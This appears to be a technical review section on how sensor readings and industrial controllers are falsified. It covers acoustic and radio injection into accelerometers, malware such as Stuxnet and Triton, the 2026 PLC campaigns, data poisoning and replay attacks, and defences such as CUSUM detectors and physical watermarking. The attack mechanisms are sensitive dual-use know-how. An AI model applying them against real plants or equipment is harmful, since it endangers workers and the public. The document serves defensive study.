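To test the effect of a casing, one accelerometer model was exposed to sound on its own and inside two phones. The resonant frequency barely changed. The false acceleration was 1.9 g for the bare chip, 2 g in one phone and 0.4 g in the other, so a casing can cut the effect to about a fifth or leave it almost unchanged. It would be unwise to assume that an enclosure protects a sensor without measuring its effect.

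Tu and colleagues ran into a problem that bare chips on a laboratory board had hidden. The sampling rate F_S of a real device drifts slightly. If the sound has frequency F = nF_S + ε, it shows up in the data at the frequency ε. When the sampling rate drifts by ΔF_S, the same sound shows up at

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon - n\,\Delta F_S$$

For a tone at a hundred times the sampling rate, a drift of 0.01 Hz in that rate moves the false signal by 1 Hz, so a reading the attacker meant to hold steady swings back and forth once a second. Tu and colleagues compensated by making the swings push mainly in one direction, which was enough to turn the motor of a self-balancing scooter and mislead a navigation app. The control is "implicit" because they steered a quantity the device calculates, such as its heading, without choosing each sensor reading.

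The percentages in the table can't be used as estimates for a plant, because the three teams counted different things and chose their own products. All three also let the attacker study an identical sensor or device beforehand. According to a survey by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, the first two teams worked from about 10 centimetres away, and Tu and colleagues reached nearly 8 metres. When the survey appeared, nobody had openly carried out such an attack outside a laboratory, although the results had prompted a national computer-emergency advisory.

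### Later work on headsets, cameras and vehicles

Huang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on the gap between a bare chip and a finished product. They studied headsets that track the wearer's head with motion sensors and cameras. They first edited recorded data (a change in m). In a walk of about ten seconds, adding a constant 2.1 m/s² to one axis put the final position 1.1 metres off. That acceleration alone would cause an error of about 105 metres (½ × 2.1 × 10²), so the cameras removed nearly all of the error. When the added value exceeded about 6 m/s², tracking failed and the software reset the position to the starting point. The error wasn't always in the same direction as the false acceleration.

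The researchers then played sound at a real headset. This caused resets and small drifts that were enough to interfere with games and with buttons in the display, but it did not give them the fine control they had assumed when editing the data. They say such control is difficult in practice because the sensor sits deep in the headset, the phase of the sound is hard to determine and conditions keep changing. The result suggests that an attacker has less control over a sensor in a product than *WALNUT* had shown for a chip under good laboratory conditions.

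The list of targets has kept growing. *Banshee* (2026) describes how sound injected into the gyroscopes that steady a tracking camera can make the tracker switch to another object. Another review titled *SoK* (2025), on autonomous vehicles, reports that researchers have used pulsed lasers to make MEMS gyroscopes vibrate, so far only in the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues compared feedback control, combinations of sensors and learned perception, and concluded that none is a complete defence.

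That last item matters for diagnosis by machine learning. A learned model can tolerate some corruption, and an attacker without access to its internals has trouble predicting how a given disturbance will affect it. But Xiao and colleagues also describe work in which researchers searched for the disturbance that misleads the model most. Such searches belong in the same category as physical changes designed against a learned model.

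### Radio energy in signal cables and earth wires

Any wire can act as an antenna. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues used this effect to alter the readings of implanted defibrillators and microphones. *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wires picked up a radio signal whose strength followed the intended false reading, and the amplifier's nonlinear response, represented by the squared term above, recovered that reading. In the defibrillators, a false heartbeat signal could stop pacing or trigger a shock.

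Engineers had known for years that radio equipment can disrupt medical devices. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen credit Foo Kune and colleagues as the first to treat this as a security problem rather than one of safety and reliability, and almost all later work on signal injection cites them. Yan and colleagues list false keystrokes, false screen touches and altered camera images among the results since then.

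Unlike sound, radio energy seldom affects the MEMS chip itself. Xiao and colleagues suppose that the chip's internal conductors, a few micrometres across, are too small to pick up ordinary radio waves. The waves instead act on the wiring between sensor and converter, so this interference enters as n. Xiao and colleagues also find that most radio attacks work only at short range, often 10 centimetres or less, and need bulky, expensive equipment.

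The building's wiring can extend that range. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) sent their disturbance along the earth wire that sockets in a building share. A voltage regulator removes fluctuations in the voltage between the two supply wires, but it doesn't remove this disturbance because the earth and the rest of the circuit fluctuate together, leaving that voltage unchanged. Inside the device, the disturbance crosses from the earth wire to the signal wire beside it through stray capacitance, the slight electrical coupling between any two neighbouring conductors.

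Both wires then carry the same disturbance, and a circuit that measured only the difference between them would cancel it. The cancellation is never perfect. If an interfering current I flows along two wires with impedances Z₁ and Z₂, the difference in voltage is

$$V = I\,(Z_1 - Z_2)$$

and it vanishes only if the two match exactly. Jiang and colleagues reach the same condition with a fuller circuit model. They point out that different components on the two sides, the layout of the board and manufacturing tolerances all upset the balance.

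The researchers tested the method on 17 sensors and two commercial systems. Among other things, they put stripes across a surveillance camera's image and false pulses into a speed sensor. The method worked on cameras and microphones from up to 15 metres away, compared with 50 centimetres and 3 metres in earlier work using radio.

Jiang and colleagues say that the signal also gets past electromagnetic shielding. This is physically plausible, because a metal enclosure blocks waves that arrive from outside, but the earth wire passes through its wall. Ground-loop currents in a plant already follow this path, and an attacker would need access only to a socket on the same earth. Insulating the sensor from the machine stops an ordinary ground loop but helps less here, because stray capacitance can carry the signal without metal contact. However, Jiang and colleagues were concerned with homes and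 offices, and their results do not show how far such a signal would travel through the heavier and noisier earthing of a factory.

### Remedies and their limits

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found that researchers had proposed far more countermeasures than they had tested, and had rarely worked out the costs. The remedies below are ordered by where they act on the signal, from the air around the sensor to the finished recording.

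**Acoustic damping** uses foam or another absorbing cover to weaken the sound before it reaches the sensor. If the cover reduces the sound by 20 dB, the attacker must produce ten times the sound pressure or, in open air, come ten times closer. *Banshee* warns that a strong enough signal still gets through, and that the material adds weight, cost and complexity. On a machine, the sensor must be mounted rigidly on the surface it measures, so the foam can go over it but not underneath.

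**Filtering before amplification.** Once an amplifier clips, the resulting offset is part of the signal and later filters cannot remove it. Trippel and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out the resonant frequency before the amplifier, or using an amplifier that can handle larger inputs. Both need additional components, and a larger amplifier also uses more power.

The filter before the ADC is harder to improve. Lowering its cut-off narrows the range of frequencies that the sensor can measure, and a sharper cut-off requires many extra parts. A designer could move the resonance further from the measuring range by stiffening the springs. But since d = a/ω₀², doubling the resonant frequency cuts the movement of the mass to a quarter. No filter can remove interference at the same frequencies as the vibration without also removing the vibration.

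**Shielding, grounding and balanced inputs.** Screened cables and metal enclosures reduce the interference that wiring picks up. Equipment that passes the usual electromagnetic compatibility tests can still be attacked. Xiao and colleagues note that the tests cover limited frequency ranges, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks on systems that had the required shielding, filtering and grounding. Foo Kune and colleagues found that balanced inputs, which measure the difference between two matched wires, weakened the injected signal by up to 30 dB, so an attacker would need up to a thousand times the power. However, *PowerRadio* exploits the imbalance that remains.

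**Varied sampling times.** A false steady reading depends on the ADC sampling at regular intervals. Trippel and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the pattern. In the first, the converter waits a random fraction of the resonant period before each sample and the software averages the results. Each sample then catches the sound at a random point in its cycle, and the average of M samples retains an error of about

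$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{2M}}$$

where A is the amplitude of the false signal. Fifty samples bring it down to a tenth. In the second, the converter takes two samples half a resonant period apart. The sound has reversed its sign in between, so averaging the pair cancels it. The cancellation is good near the expected frequency. At 5% away from it, about 8% of the false signal remains.

Both methods reduced the false signal on two accelerometers. They need a converter whose timing the software controls, and they fail once the amplifier has clipped. They also rely on real motion being much slower than the resonance. Footsteps are that slow, but a diagnosis may depend on the fast ringing of a bearing housing. Taking samples in pairs would weaken a real vibration at half the resonant frequency by about 30%, and averaging over fifty samples would wipe out much slower vibrations, so the methods could do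 more harm to vibration monitoring than the attack does.

Redundant motion sensors of different kinds can protect against acoustic interference. They usually have different resonances, so a tone that disturbs one does not affect the other. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several sensing elements with different resonances into one accelerometer, which would cost less than separate devices. The protection fails if the disturbance arrives through wiring that all the sensors share. It also depends on how the software combines their readings. Sometimes one sensor dominates the result, and researchers have taken control of the combined estimate by falsifying only that sensor's readings.

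Zhang and colleagues detect injected signals using the pixels along the edge of an image sensor that a cover keeps permanently dark. Interference can still change the values of these pixels even though light cannot reach them. If a disturbance has a 90% chance of going undetected in one row of the image, the chance that it goes undetected in all 50 rows is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, provided the noise in different rows is independent. The method needs no extra hardware and reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% in their tests.

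A vibration recorder may have an unused input that could serve the same purpose as a camera's dark pixels. Xiao and colleagues describe a related design, a dummy circuit that picks up interference like the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report another, in which the system switches the sensor off at secret moments and checks for a signal. These methods would reveal interference in the wiring. They would probably miss sound, because it acts on the sensor's mass and disappears from the reading when the sensor is off.

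A system that detects an attack also needs a way to respond. In *HEMA*, Yedla Ravi, Kabir and Ray (2025) built a small teaching vehicle whose wheel-speed sensor disagrees with its motion sensor during an acoustic attack. The disagreement is plain in the data, but the vehicle still jerks and wanders off course because nothing in it responds to the disagreement. Some designs subtract an estimate of the injected signal. Barua and Al Faruque object that the device making the estimate is never in quite the same place as the sensor, so it measures a slightly different disturbance. Subtraction also can't restore what is lost when the sensor saturates, because the flattened part of the signal no longer contains the information.

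### Piezoelectric accelerometers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from consumer MEMS chips, while much industrial vibration monitoring relies on piezoelectric accelerometers. There appears to be no public test of deliberate acoustic or electromagnetic injection against an industrial piezoelectric accelerometer. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's survey includes attacks on medical devices, microphones, cameras, hard drives and MEMS sensors, but none on a piezoelectric accelerometer. The discussion below is therefore inferred from physics.

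Sound should be much less effective. A piezoelectric accelerometer also has a mass and a spring, with the crystal as the spring, so it has a resonance. But pressure acts on an area, and the resistance to it grows with thickness. A pressure p accelerates a free plate of density ρ and thickness h by

$$a = \frac{p}{\rho h}$$

A given sound pressure accelerates a silicon plate 20 micrometres thick about 800 times as much as a steel block 5 millimetres thick. This estimate is crude because both kinds of sensor sit in a package that weakens the sound, and a lightly damped resonance could reduce the difference. Makers of piezoelectric accelerometers measure the response to loud noise and often state it in the datasheet, but they have ordinary industrial noise in mind rather than a tone chosen to match the sensor's resonance.

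Electromagnetic interference probably carries over better, since it depends more on cables and amplifiers than on the sensing element. Some piezoelectric accelerometers send a very small charge along the cable to a separate amplifier, and any interference the cable picks up is large by comparison. Others have an amplifier in the casing and send a stronger signal. Either type may have many metres of cable in a plant, compared with a few centimetres of wiring at most in a phone.

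A recorder that filters its input well and then samples it quickly is also less prone to aliasing than the slow converters in phones and fitness trackers. Piezoelectric systems normally block constant signals, so they would suppress a steady false reading, but a fluctuating one could still get through.

Some industrial monitors use MEMS accelerometers, and the published results apply much more closely to these. Such monitors may give inaccurate readings even without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues learned from system developers that MEMS vibration sensors were inaccurate when mounted at certain places on a computer's main board, because the assembled board had its own resonances.

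## Malware and intruders that change readings, displays or control logic

An intruder in the plant's computers can bypass the sensor and write false numbers into the data. Chen and Yan list this as a "computer virus", although the intruders in the best-documented recent campaign seem not to have used one.

### Four things an intruder can alter

| What the intruder alters | Effect on the reading r | Would a diagnosis model pick it up? |
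|---|---|---|
| Readings on their way to the controller or model | Adds m | Only if the false values look abnormal |
| Control logic | May change the true motion s | Perhaps, if the vibration data travel separately |
| The operator display | None | No |
| Stored or training data | None, but may change the model at its next training | No |

The most direct attack is to falsify the readings. If an intruder feeds the model a recording of the same pump from a healthy week, the model will label the pump healthy, because the readings were taken when it was healthy. In a control loop, a false tank level can make a pump run dry, which changes its vibration. The pump's vibration data would show this unless the intruder had altered them too. Vibration sensors often have their own cables and recorder, so an intruder who controls the PLC doesn't necessarily control the vibration data.

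Altered control logic changes what the machine does. If it makes the Case Western motor run 10% too fast, a pit in the inner race produces about 178 impacts a second instead of 162. A model trained only to identify bearing faults has no label for "wrong speed", and the classifier that Wheat and colleagues tested did badly at unfamiliar speeds, so such a model would probably misdiagnose the bearing. A model that flags any departure from normal is more likely to detect the change. But if the new logic only disables an alarm, the machine moves exactly as before until the alarm is needed, and no vibration model can detect the change.

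The display comes after the model, so malware or an intruder that changes the display can keep a correct diagnosis from reaching the staff. Making the model more accurate doesn't prevent this.

Changing stored data can corrupt a model before anyone uses it, which is known as poisoning. Take the simplest possible monitor, which raises an alarm when RMS vibration exceeds the healthy average by three standard deviations. If healthy windows average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 1.3. Now let one stored window in ten come from a damaged machine that reads 2.0. The average rises to 1.1, and the standard deviation to

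$$\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1^2 + 0.9\times 0.1\times(2.0-1.0)^2} \approx 0.31$$

so the new limit is about 2.04. The damaged machine now passes as healthy. An engineer who files the wrong recordings by mistake would cause the same error.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Two older incidents show what intruders can do to logic, readings and safety systems. The first was Stuxnet, a computer worm that an antivirus company discovered in June 2010. It had reprogrammed the controllers of gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. News organisations attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has openly admitted responsibility. It typically entered networks without an internet connection through infected USB drives. By the end of September 2010 it had infected more than 100,000 computers, but it did little harm to those without the industrial software it targeted.

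At Natanz, Stuxnet changed both the control logic and the readings. It sent the centrifuges commands that made them tear themselves apart, while showing operators a loop of readings from normal operation. The false readings also kept the system from shutting down in response to the abnormal behaviour. Iran reportedly lost about 1,000 centrifuges, almost a fifth of its total.

A diagnosis model given the falsified data would have classified the machines as healthy throughout. An accelerometer with its own cable and recorder would presumably have registered the changes, since Stuxnet could only falsify data that passed through the systems it controlled.

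The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers used only to shut the process down when pressure, temperature or another quantity passes a dangerous limit. In June the intruders set off the safety system, perhaps by accident, and the plant shut down temporarily. Staff attributed this to a mechanical problem. After a second shutdown in August, an investigation found the malware. Nobody was hurt, but disabling such a system removes the last automatic barrier between a process fault and an accident. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian research institute that it said had built the tools used in the attack.

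Triton did not need to change any readings. Disabling a plant's safety system does not change how its pumps and compressors vibrate, so vibration monitoring does not protect against this kind of attack. Someone had also left several physical keys on the safety controllers in a position that allowed changes, which is directly relevant to one of the defences US agencies recommended in 2026.

### The 2026 campaign against exposed controllers

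Seven agencies, including the FBI, published the joint US advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), on 7 April and updated it on 22 July. Since at least March, intruders whom the agencies link to Iran had been disrupting controllers exposed to the internet in the water, energy and government sectors, including local municipalities.

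The intruders copied the controllers' project files, which hold the program and its settings. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA then found that program logic was missing or changed and that operator displays showed manipulated data. The changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators.

At one site, the intruders kept the logic that ran the process but added instructions that overrode the ones responsible for safe operating limits. This is subtler than wiping the program because the plant runs normally as long as the process stays within its limits, and any vibration signal would also look normal. The advisory does not report false readings being sent to a controller or tampering with training data.

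The same agencies had already seen a cruder campaign, which began in November 2023. A group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their valid logic with malicious code, some of which investigators still find. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the newer campaign to the same group. Its report, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), describes attacks on water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain that shifted from defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, adds that the group went from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting several manufacturers' equipment over 18 months.

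The intruders apparently did not need custom malware. They probably connected with standard engineering software, so their traffic could pass for an engineer's normal session, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes Unit 42's findings. The FBI and its partners also report that the intruders used the manufacturers' own programming software. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that Siemens, whose security team took part in the research, has found no previously unknown vulnerabilities in its industrial products and attributes the problem to exposure and configuration.

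The group could have written malware if it had needed to. *(TLP:CLEAR) A Deep Dive into the Iranian-Backed CyberAv3ngers*, from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, attributes earlier malware for industrial and internet-connected devices to the group. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, so it is of limited use against an intruder who sends valid commands from legitimate software.

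### How much damage the reports establish

The FBI and its partners confirm operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". According to ThreatRoundup, Unit 42's report does not claim that anyone's water became unsafe. Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] CyberAv3ngers*, says more broadly that the report establishes neither physical damage nor a successful intrusion at every target. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, describes the group as growing bolder and more destructive. That description fits the change in what the group tampers with, but it doesn't show how many machines were damaged.

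Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) reports that an attack on 26 and 27 July disrupted water and wastewater operations in more than 30 Minnesota communities. The security company LevelBlue (2026) saw technical similarities to the Iranian-linked campaign, but as of early August neither federal nor state authorities had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

In the other incident, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France in October. The Hacker News reports that they forced units into continuous heating and defrosting to spoil the food, and links the attack to the same group. The attack changed what the machines actually did, so a sensor on one of those units would have correctly shown the refrigerator heating its contents.

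### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies issued a second joint advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies describe intruders who use AI to write attack scripts from public information about the controllers and disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. In their view, AI greatly reduces the expertise and time this work takes. The most targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food.

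The agencies call the threat active, but the activity they describe is mostly preparation. They think the intruders are probably studying particular facilities and testing methods on particular controller models so that they can cause disruption later. In the advisory, the agencies say that stoppages, safety incidents and damaged equipment could result, but they confirm no damage at any plant. The NSA (2026) used the same conditional wording when it announced the advisory on 19 August.

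The intruders have read from and written to areas of controller memory that hold working data. The agencies are unsure why, and list reconnaissance, a test of capabilities and preparation for a later attack as possibilities. This kind of write access could let an intruder falsify a reading after it reaches the controller, which is a change to m.

Monitoring software used for machine diagnosis often polls controllers for readings at regular intervals, so a security rule that allows anything resembling a monitoring tool would also let these disguised scripts through. Genuine monitoring tools mostly read data, so one that writes to a controller deserves attention. The agencies advise plants to watch for writes outside scheduled maintenance.

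### Compared with small, computed perturbations

Researchers in adversarial machine learning usually look for the smallest change that alters a model's output. None of the intruders described here had much reason to keep their changes small. Stuxnet replaced the readings outright, and the 2026 intruders rewrote control logic and displays.

Replaying old data is in fact an enormous perturbation by the usual measure. Let x_now be the reading the model should have received and x_old the healthy recording that replaces it. The perturbation is their difference. If the two have the same power P and their waveforms are unrelated, the difference has power 2P, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

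$$10\log_{10}\frac{P}{2P} \approx -3\ \text{dB}$$

A computed change 30 dB below the signal has about 2,000 times less power than the change introduced by a replay. Yet an engineer looking at the replayed waveform would see nothing strange, because it is a real recording of the same machine. The ratio measures how far the reading has moved from the true value, which has little to do with how suspicious it looks.

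A replay isn't an adversarial example under Champneys and colleagues' definition, because it would fool a good engineer as well as the model. Training a classifier to resist small perturbations therefore does nothing against a replay, since the classifier already gives the right answer for the data it receives.

An intruder at the controller may not have access to the waveform. The Case Western recorder took 12,000 samples a second, but a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds handles only 100 values a second from each input. The controller is more likely to receive a summary, such as RMS amplitude. The intruder can then hide a fault by substituting one plausible low number, without computing a perturbation against a model.

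The advantage of a computed perturbation over a replay is that a small change added to the live signal would leave it following the machine. A replayed recording contains the old speed and load, so if an operator slows the motor, the vibration doesn't change to match, and statistical checks can exploit the mismatch. But to add a perturbation, the intruder would have to alter the waveform continuously before it reached the model, and would need either knowledge of the model or a way to test it. That is much more work than any of these incidents seems to have required.

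None of these incidents is known to involve an intruder computing a perturbation against an industrial diagnosis model. The FBI advisory mentions neither a learned model nor a computed perturbation. In the August advisory, the intruders use AI to write scripts, and their targets are ordinary controllers. Stuxnet and Triton also attacked controllers. The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, which plants seldom investigate as a possible intrusion.

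### Defences against altered logic and data

Both advisories recommend that plants take their controllers off the public internet. Staff who need remote access should use a gateway that requires more than a password and controls who can connect. These measures would have blocked the reported way into the exposed controllers, but not Stuxnet, which needed only an infected USB drive.

Closing the connection also does not undo changes an intruder has made. Wes recommends keeping an incident open until qualified engineers have verified the control and safety logic, because a network team can confirm that the route is closed but not what the controller is running.

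Some controllers have a physical switch with a "run" position that prevents anyone from changing the program remotely. The FBI and its partners advise leaving it there except during updates. This simple measure is unusually strong because a remote intruder can't turn the switch. But it depends on staff turning the switch back every time, which can fail, as the keys at the Saudi plant show. Staff should also check the program before they turn the switch, because the run position will lock in a malicious program too. The switch protects only the program, so displays and readings need other safeguards.

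The agencies recommend looking for altered logic by comparing the program on each controller with a known good copy, both visually and with the manufacturer's integrity-checking tools. The July update emphasizes reusable code modules, where the intruders had made some of their changes. An engineer who checks only the main program could miss changes in a module it calls. Plants should keep backups offline and check them before restoring them, or they may reinstall the intruders' changes.

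Stuxnet hid its changes by interfering with the communication between the engineering software and the controller, so this comparison could have shown the expected program if it was made from an infected computer. The comparison therefore has to run on a computer the intruder hasn't reached. The FBI and its partners advise wiping and reinstalling any other devices that the intruders appear to have connected to.

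A mismatch isn't proof of an intrusion either, since engineers change programs for good reasons and don't always update the reference copy. The NSA and its partners suggest looking for changes that have no matching work order, but this only works if the plant keeps its work orders up to date.

Authenticating the data is the most direct defence against false readings, but the advisories give less guidance on it. They call for strong authentication of the people and devices that connect, which does not prove that a particular reading came from a particular sensor. The closest recommendation, which IntelFusions attributes to Unit 42, is to switch on the industrial communication protocol's security features where equipment supports them.

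A common way to authenticate a reading uses a secret key k that the sender and receiver share. For reading number i, with value r, the sender computes a short tag

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(i, r)$$

and sends it along with the reading. MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the tags differ. Someone without the key who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸. Including the number i prevents replay, because an old reading carries an old number, and changing the number invalidates the tag.

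The tag protects a reading only between the device that computes the tag and the device that checks it. If an intruder takes over the controller that holds the key, false readings will carry valid tags. A reading that sound or interference falsified at the sensor will also carry a valid tag. Tags should therefore be computed as close to the sensor and checked as close to the model as possible, though many older sensors have no processor to compute them.

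For data historians, the NSA and its partners suggest gateways that physically allow data to flow only out of the control network. An intruder who gets into the historian from the office network then can't use that connection to reach the controllers. The stored readings remain exposed, and a diagnosis model may later learn from them. Tags kept with the recordings would reveal any later change, but they would not show that an engineer had originally labelled a recording wrongly.

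## Checking readings against the physics of the process

An authentication tag proves that nobody has changed a reading since a device tagged it, but the reading may already have been false by then. Another safeguard checks whether the readings fit the physical relations between quantities in a machine. For example, the water level in a tank must rise when more water flows in than out. If the readings break such a relation, either a reading is wrong or the machine has stopped behaving as it used to.

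### From residual to alarm

First, a model of the process predicts the next reading from earlier readings and the commands sent to the machine. Software then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and the difference is the residual. It adds up the amounts by which successive residuals exceed an allowance b, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Engineers call this total the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

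$$S(k) = \max\big(0,\; S(k-1) + |\text{residual}(k)| - b\big)$$

With b = 0.5, a steady residual of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the sum at every sample, so the sum reaches a threshold of 2 at the fifth sample. One residual of 0.9 could easily be noise, but a run of them probably isn't. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long period of small residuals doesn't delay the next alarm.

The choice of b trades false alarms against missed errors. Suppose ordinary noise produces residuals that average 0.4 in size, and the threshold stays at 2:

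| Allowance b | Steady residual of 0.9 | Steady residual of 0.6 | Ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Alarm at sample 4 | Alarm at sample 7 | A false alarm every 20 samples or so |
| 0.5 | Alarm at sample 5 | Alarm at sample 20 | Occasional false alarms |
| 0.8 | Alarm at sample 20 | No alarm, ever | Almost no false alarms |

Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but delays true alarms. An attacker who can keep every residual below b never triggers an alarm, however long the attack lasts.

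An alarm shows only that the readings and the model disagree. This is a problem for vibration diagnosis because a cracked bearing also makes a machine depart from a model of its healthy behaviour. The residual alone doesn't show whether the cause is a fault, a falsified reading or a poor model.

### A test on buildings and bridges

Some tall buildings and bridges use computer-controlled dampers to reduce vibration. Sensors measure the sway, a computer works out a response, and actuators push against the motion or adjust how strongly a damper resists it. In *You Make Me Tremble*, Zambrano, Palacio-Betancur and colleagues (2021) used standard engineering models of a 20-storey steel building and a highway bridge to simulate attacks on such systems. The attacker cut dampers off from their controller in some simulations and sent the actuators false commands in others.

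They measured damage to the building by inter-storey drift, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the floor below, divided by the height of the storey:

$$\text{drift}_i = \frac{q_i - q_{i-1}}{h_i}$$

Here q is the displacement of a floor and h is the height of the storey. A 1% drift in a 4-metre storey is 4 centimetres. The American standard they cite allows 1% for essential buildings such as hospitals and 2% for most ordinary ones. They treat 1% as the boundary between repairable and irreparable damage. For the bridge, they set the safe limit for mid-span displacement at 2% of its height, because beyond that concrete may start to break away from the columns.

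| Simulated structure | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building with many adjustable dampers, in an earthquake | Five dampers disabled | Drift above 1% |
| Building with one large active damper, in an earthquake | The damper disabled | Drift above 1% on floors that had stayed within the limit |
| Same building, damper also tuned with a spring, no earthquake | False commands | Drift above 1% on every floor, up to 3% at the roof |
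| Highway bridge, in an earthquake | Five of 20 dampers disabled | Displacement above 2% |

These results come from attacks that the researchers optimised using knowledge of the structure. Each actuator is weak compared with a building, and Zambrano and colleagues say that most random attacks would have no significant effect.

For the defence, they combined a model of the building with a cumulative sum for each sensor, setting b slightly above the average residual without an attack. Their first version raised false alarms in every earthquake because the model predicted the building's motion only from the commands to the damper, so all the motion caused by the earthquake appeared in the residual. They fixed this by adding a measurement of ground motion and retuning the detector on 1,000 simulated earthquakes. In the test with a disabled damper, the new version raised an alarm at 4.78 seconds,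 before the drift had reached 1%, and it detected false commands even sooner.

Two scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the false alarms are relevant to factories because a pump starting up on the same floor can cause them in a vibration model, just as the earthquake did here. In both cases, the remedy is to measure the disturbance and include it in the prediction.

Adding sensors doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the controller. The controller can send a harmful command and report that same command to the detector. The building then moves as the physics predicts, so the residual stays small. Zambrano and colleagues say that to detect this, the detector also needs a model of the control system to calculate which command the controller should have sent.

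### False readings that agree with the model

The operators of a power grid can't measure everything they need to know. They estimate the state of the grid, for instance the voltage angles at its nodes, from a larger number of meter readings. In the simplified linear model, the readings z and the state x are related by

$$z = Hx + e$$

where the matrix H describes how the grid is connected and e is measurement error. Software finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best and computes the residual z − Hx̂. If three meters are consistent with one state and a fourth is far off, no state fits all four and the residual is large. An alarm follows when its length exceeds a threshold τ. For normally distributed meter errors, the squared length (in units of the error variance) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, for m meters and n unknowns, so engineers can set τ to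 give whatever rate of false alarms they will accept.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this test can miss false readings. If the changes to the readings are consistent with one another under the estimator's model, the estimate shifts to match them and the residual does not change. The residual measures only how well the readings fit together, and false readings can fit together as well as true ones.

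Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain that the attacker must know the current configuration of the grid, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and which normally only the control centre has. The attacker must also tamper with the meters, many of them in protected substations, or alter their readings before the estimator uses them. But in simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering the readings of 10 was usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one estimated quantity.

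Liu and colleagues also mention that the linear model loses accuracy on large grids, which may weaken the attack, and that experienced operators might notice a problem even if the software did not detect it.

The result applies to any detector that compares readings only with a model and with one another. Such a detector depends on spare measurements, because when there are exactly as many meters as unknowns, some state fits any set of readings perfectly and the residual is always zero. Extra sensors therefore help, as they do against sound and interference, but they add little protection if an intruder can alter them too.

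### Why a replay looks normal, and how a hidden signal exposes it

An intruder who replays old readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, needs no model of the process, because those readings came from the real process and already obey its physics. If the controller computes its commands from the replayed readings, the commands match them too. Sinopoli's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the method to intruders in films who record a security camera's picture and play it back during the robbery. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) describes readings replayed from steady operation as statistically correct, so they can pass ordinary detectors.

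In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, and the process's response to that signal appears in genuine readings. A recording contains the response to an old signal instead of the current one.

The arithmetic is short. Let y be the reading, u the command, w the secret signal and e the noise, in a process where

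$$y_{t+1} = Ay_t + B(u_t + w_t) + e_t$$

The detector knows the signal and predicts Ay_t + B(u_t + w_t), so in normal operation the residual is just e_t. During a replay, the readings contain the response to the old signal w′, while the prediction uses the current one. The residual becomes

$$e'_t + B(w'_t - w_t)$$

If the noise has variance Q and the watermark signal has variance U, the variance of the residual rises from Q to Q + 2B²U. Without a watermark, the second term is zero, and the residual is ordinary noise from the day of the recording.

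The same signal disturbs the process all the time, including the months or years when nobody is attacking. In a simple loop whose command is proportional to the reading, the variance of the controlled quantity grows in proportion to Q + B²U. For an alarm threshold that gives false alarms at 0.5% of samples, the trade looks like this:

| Watermark strength, B²U/Q | Chance of an alarm at each replayed sample | Variance of the process in normal operation |
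|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 11% | 2 |
| 10 | 54% | 11 |

A detector can pick up a weak signal more reliably by combining many samples. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that the residual correlates with the secret signal during a replay but not in normal operation. At a strength of 0.1, the correlation is about −0.29, which can be distinguished from chance after roughly a hundred samples. A plant that can wait that long can detect the replay while accepting about 10% more variance. Whether a hundred samples is soon enough depends on what the intruder is doing to the machine in the meantime.

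In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) optimise detection "by conceding control performance". *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) proposes a signal built from randomly delayed estimates of the process's state, and applies it to a temperature-control example. The design requires much more analysis than a conventional watermark, but the researchers think it could improve both detection and control.

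### Watermarks on machine tools

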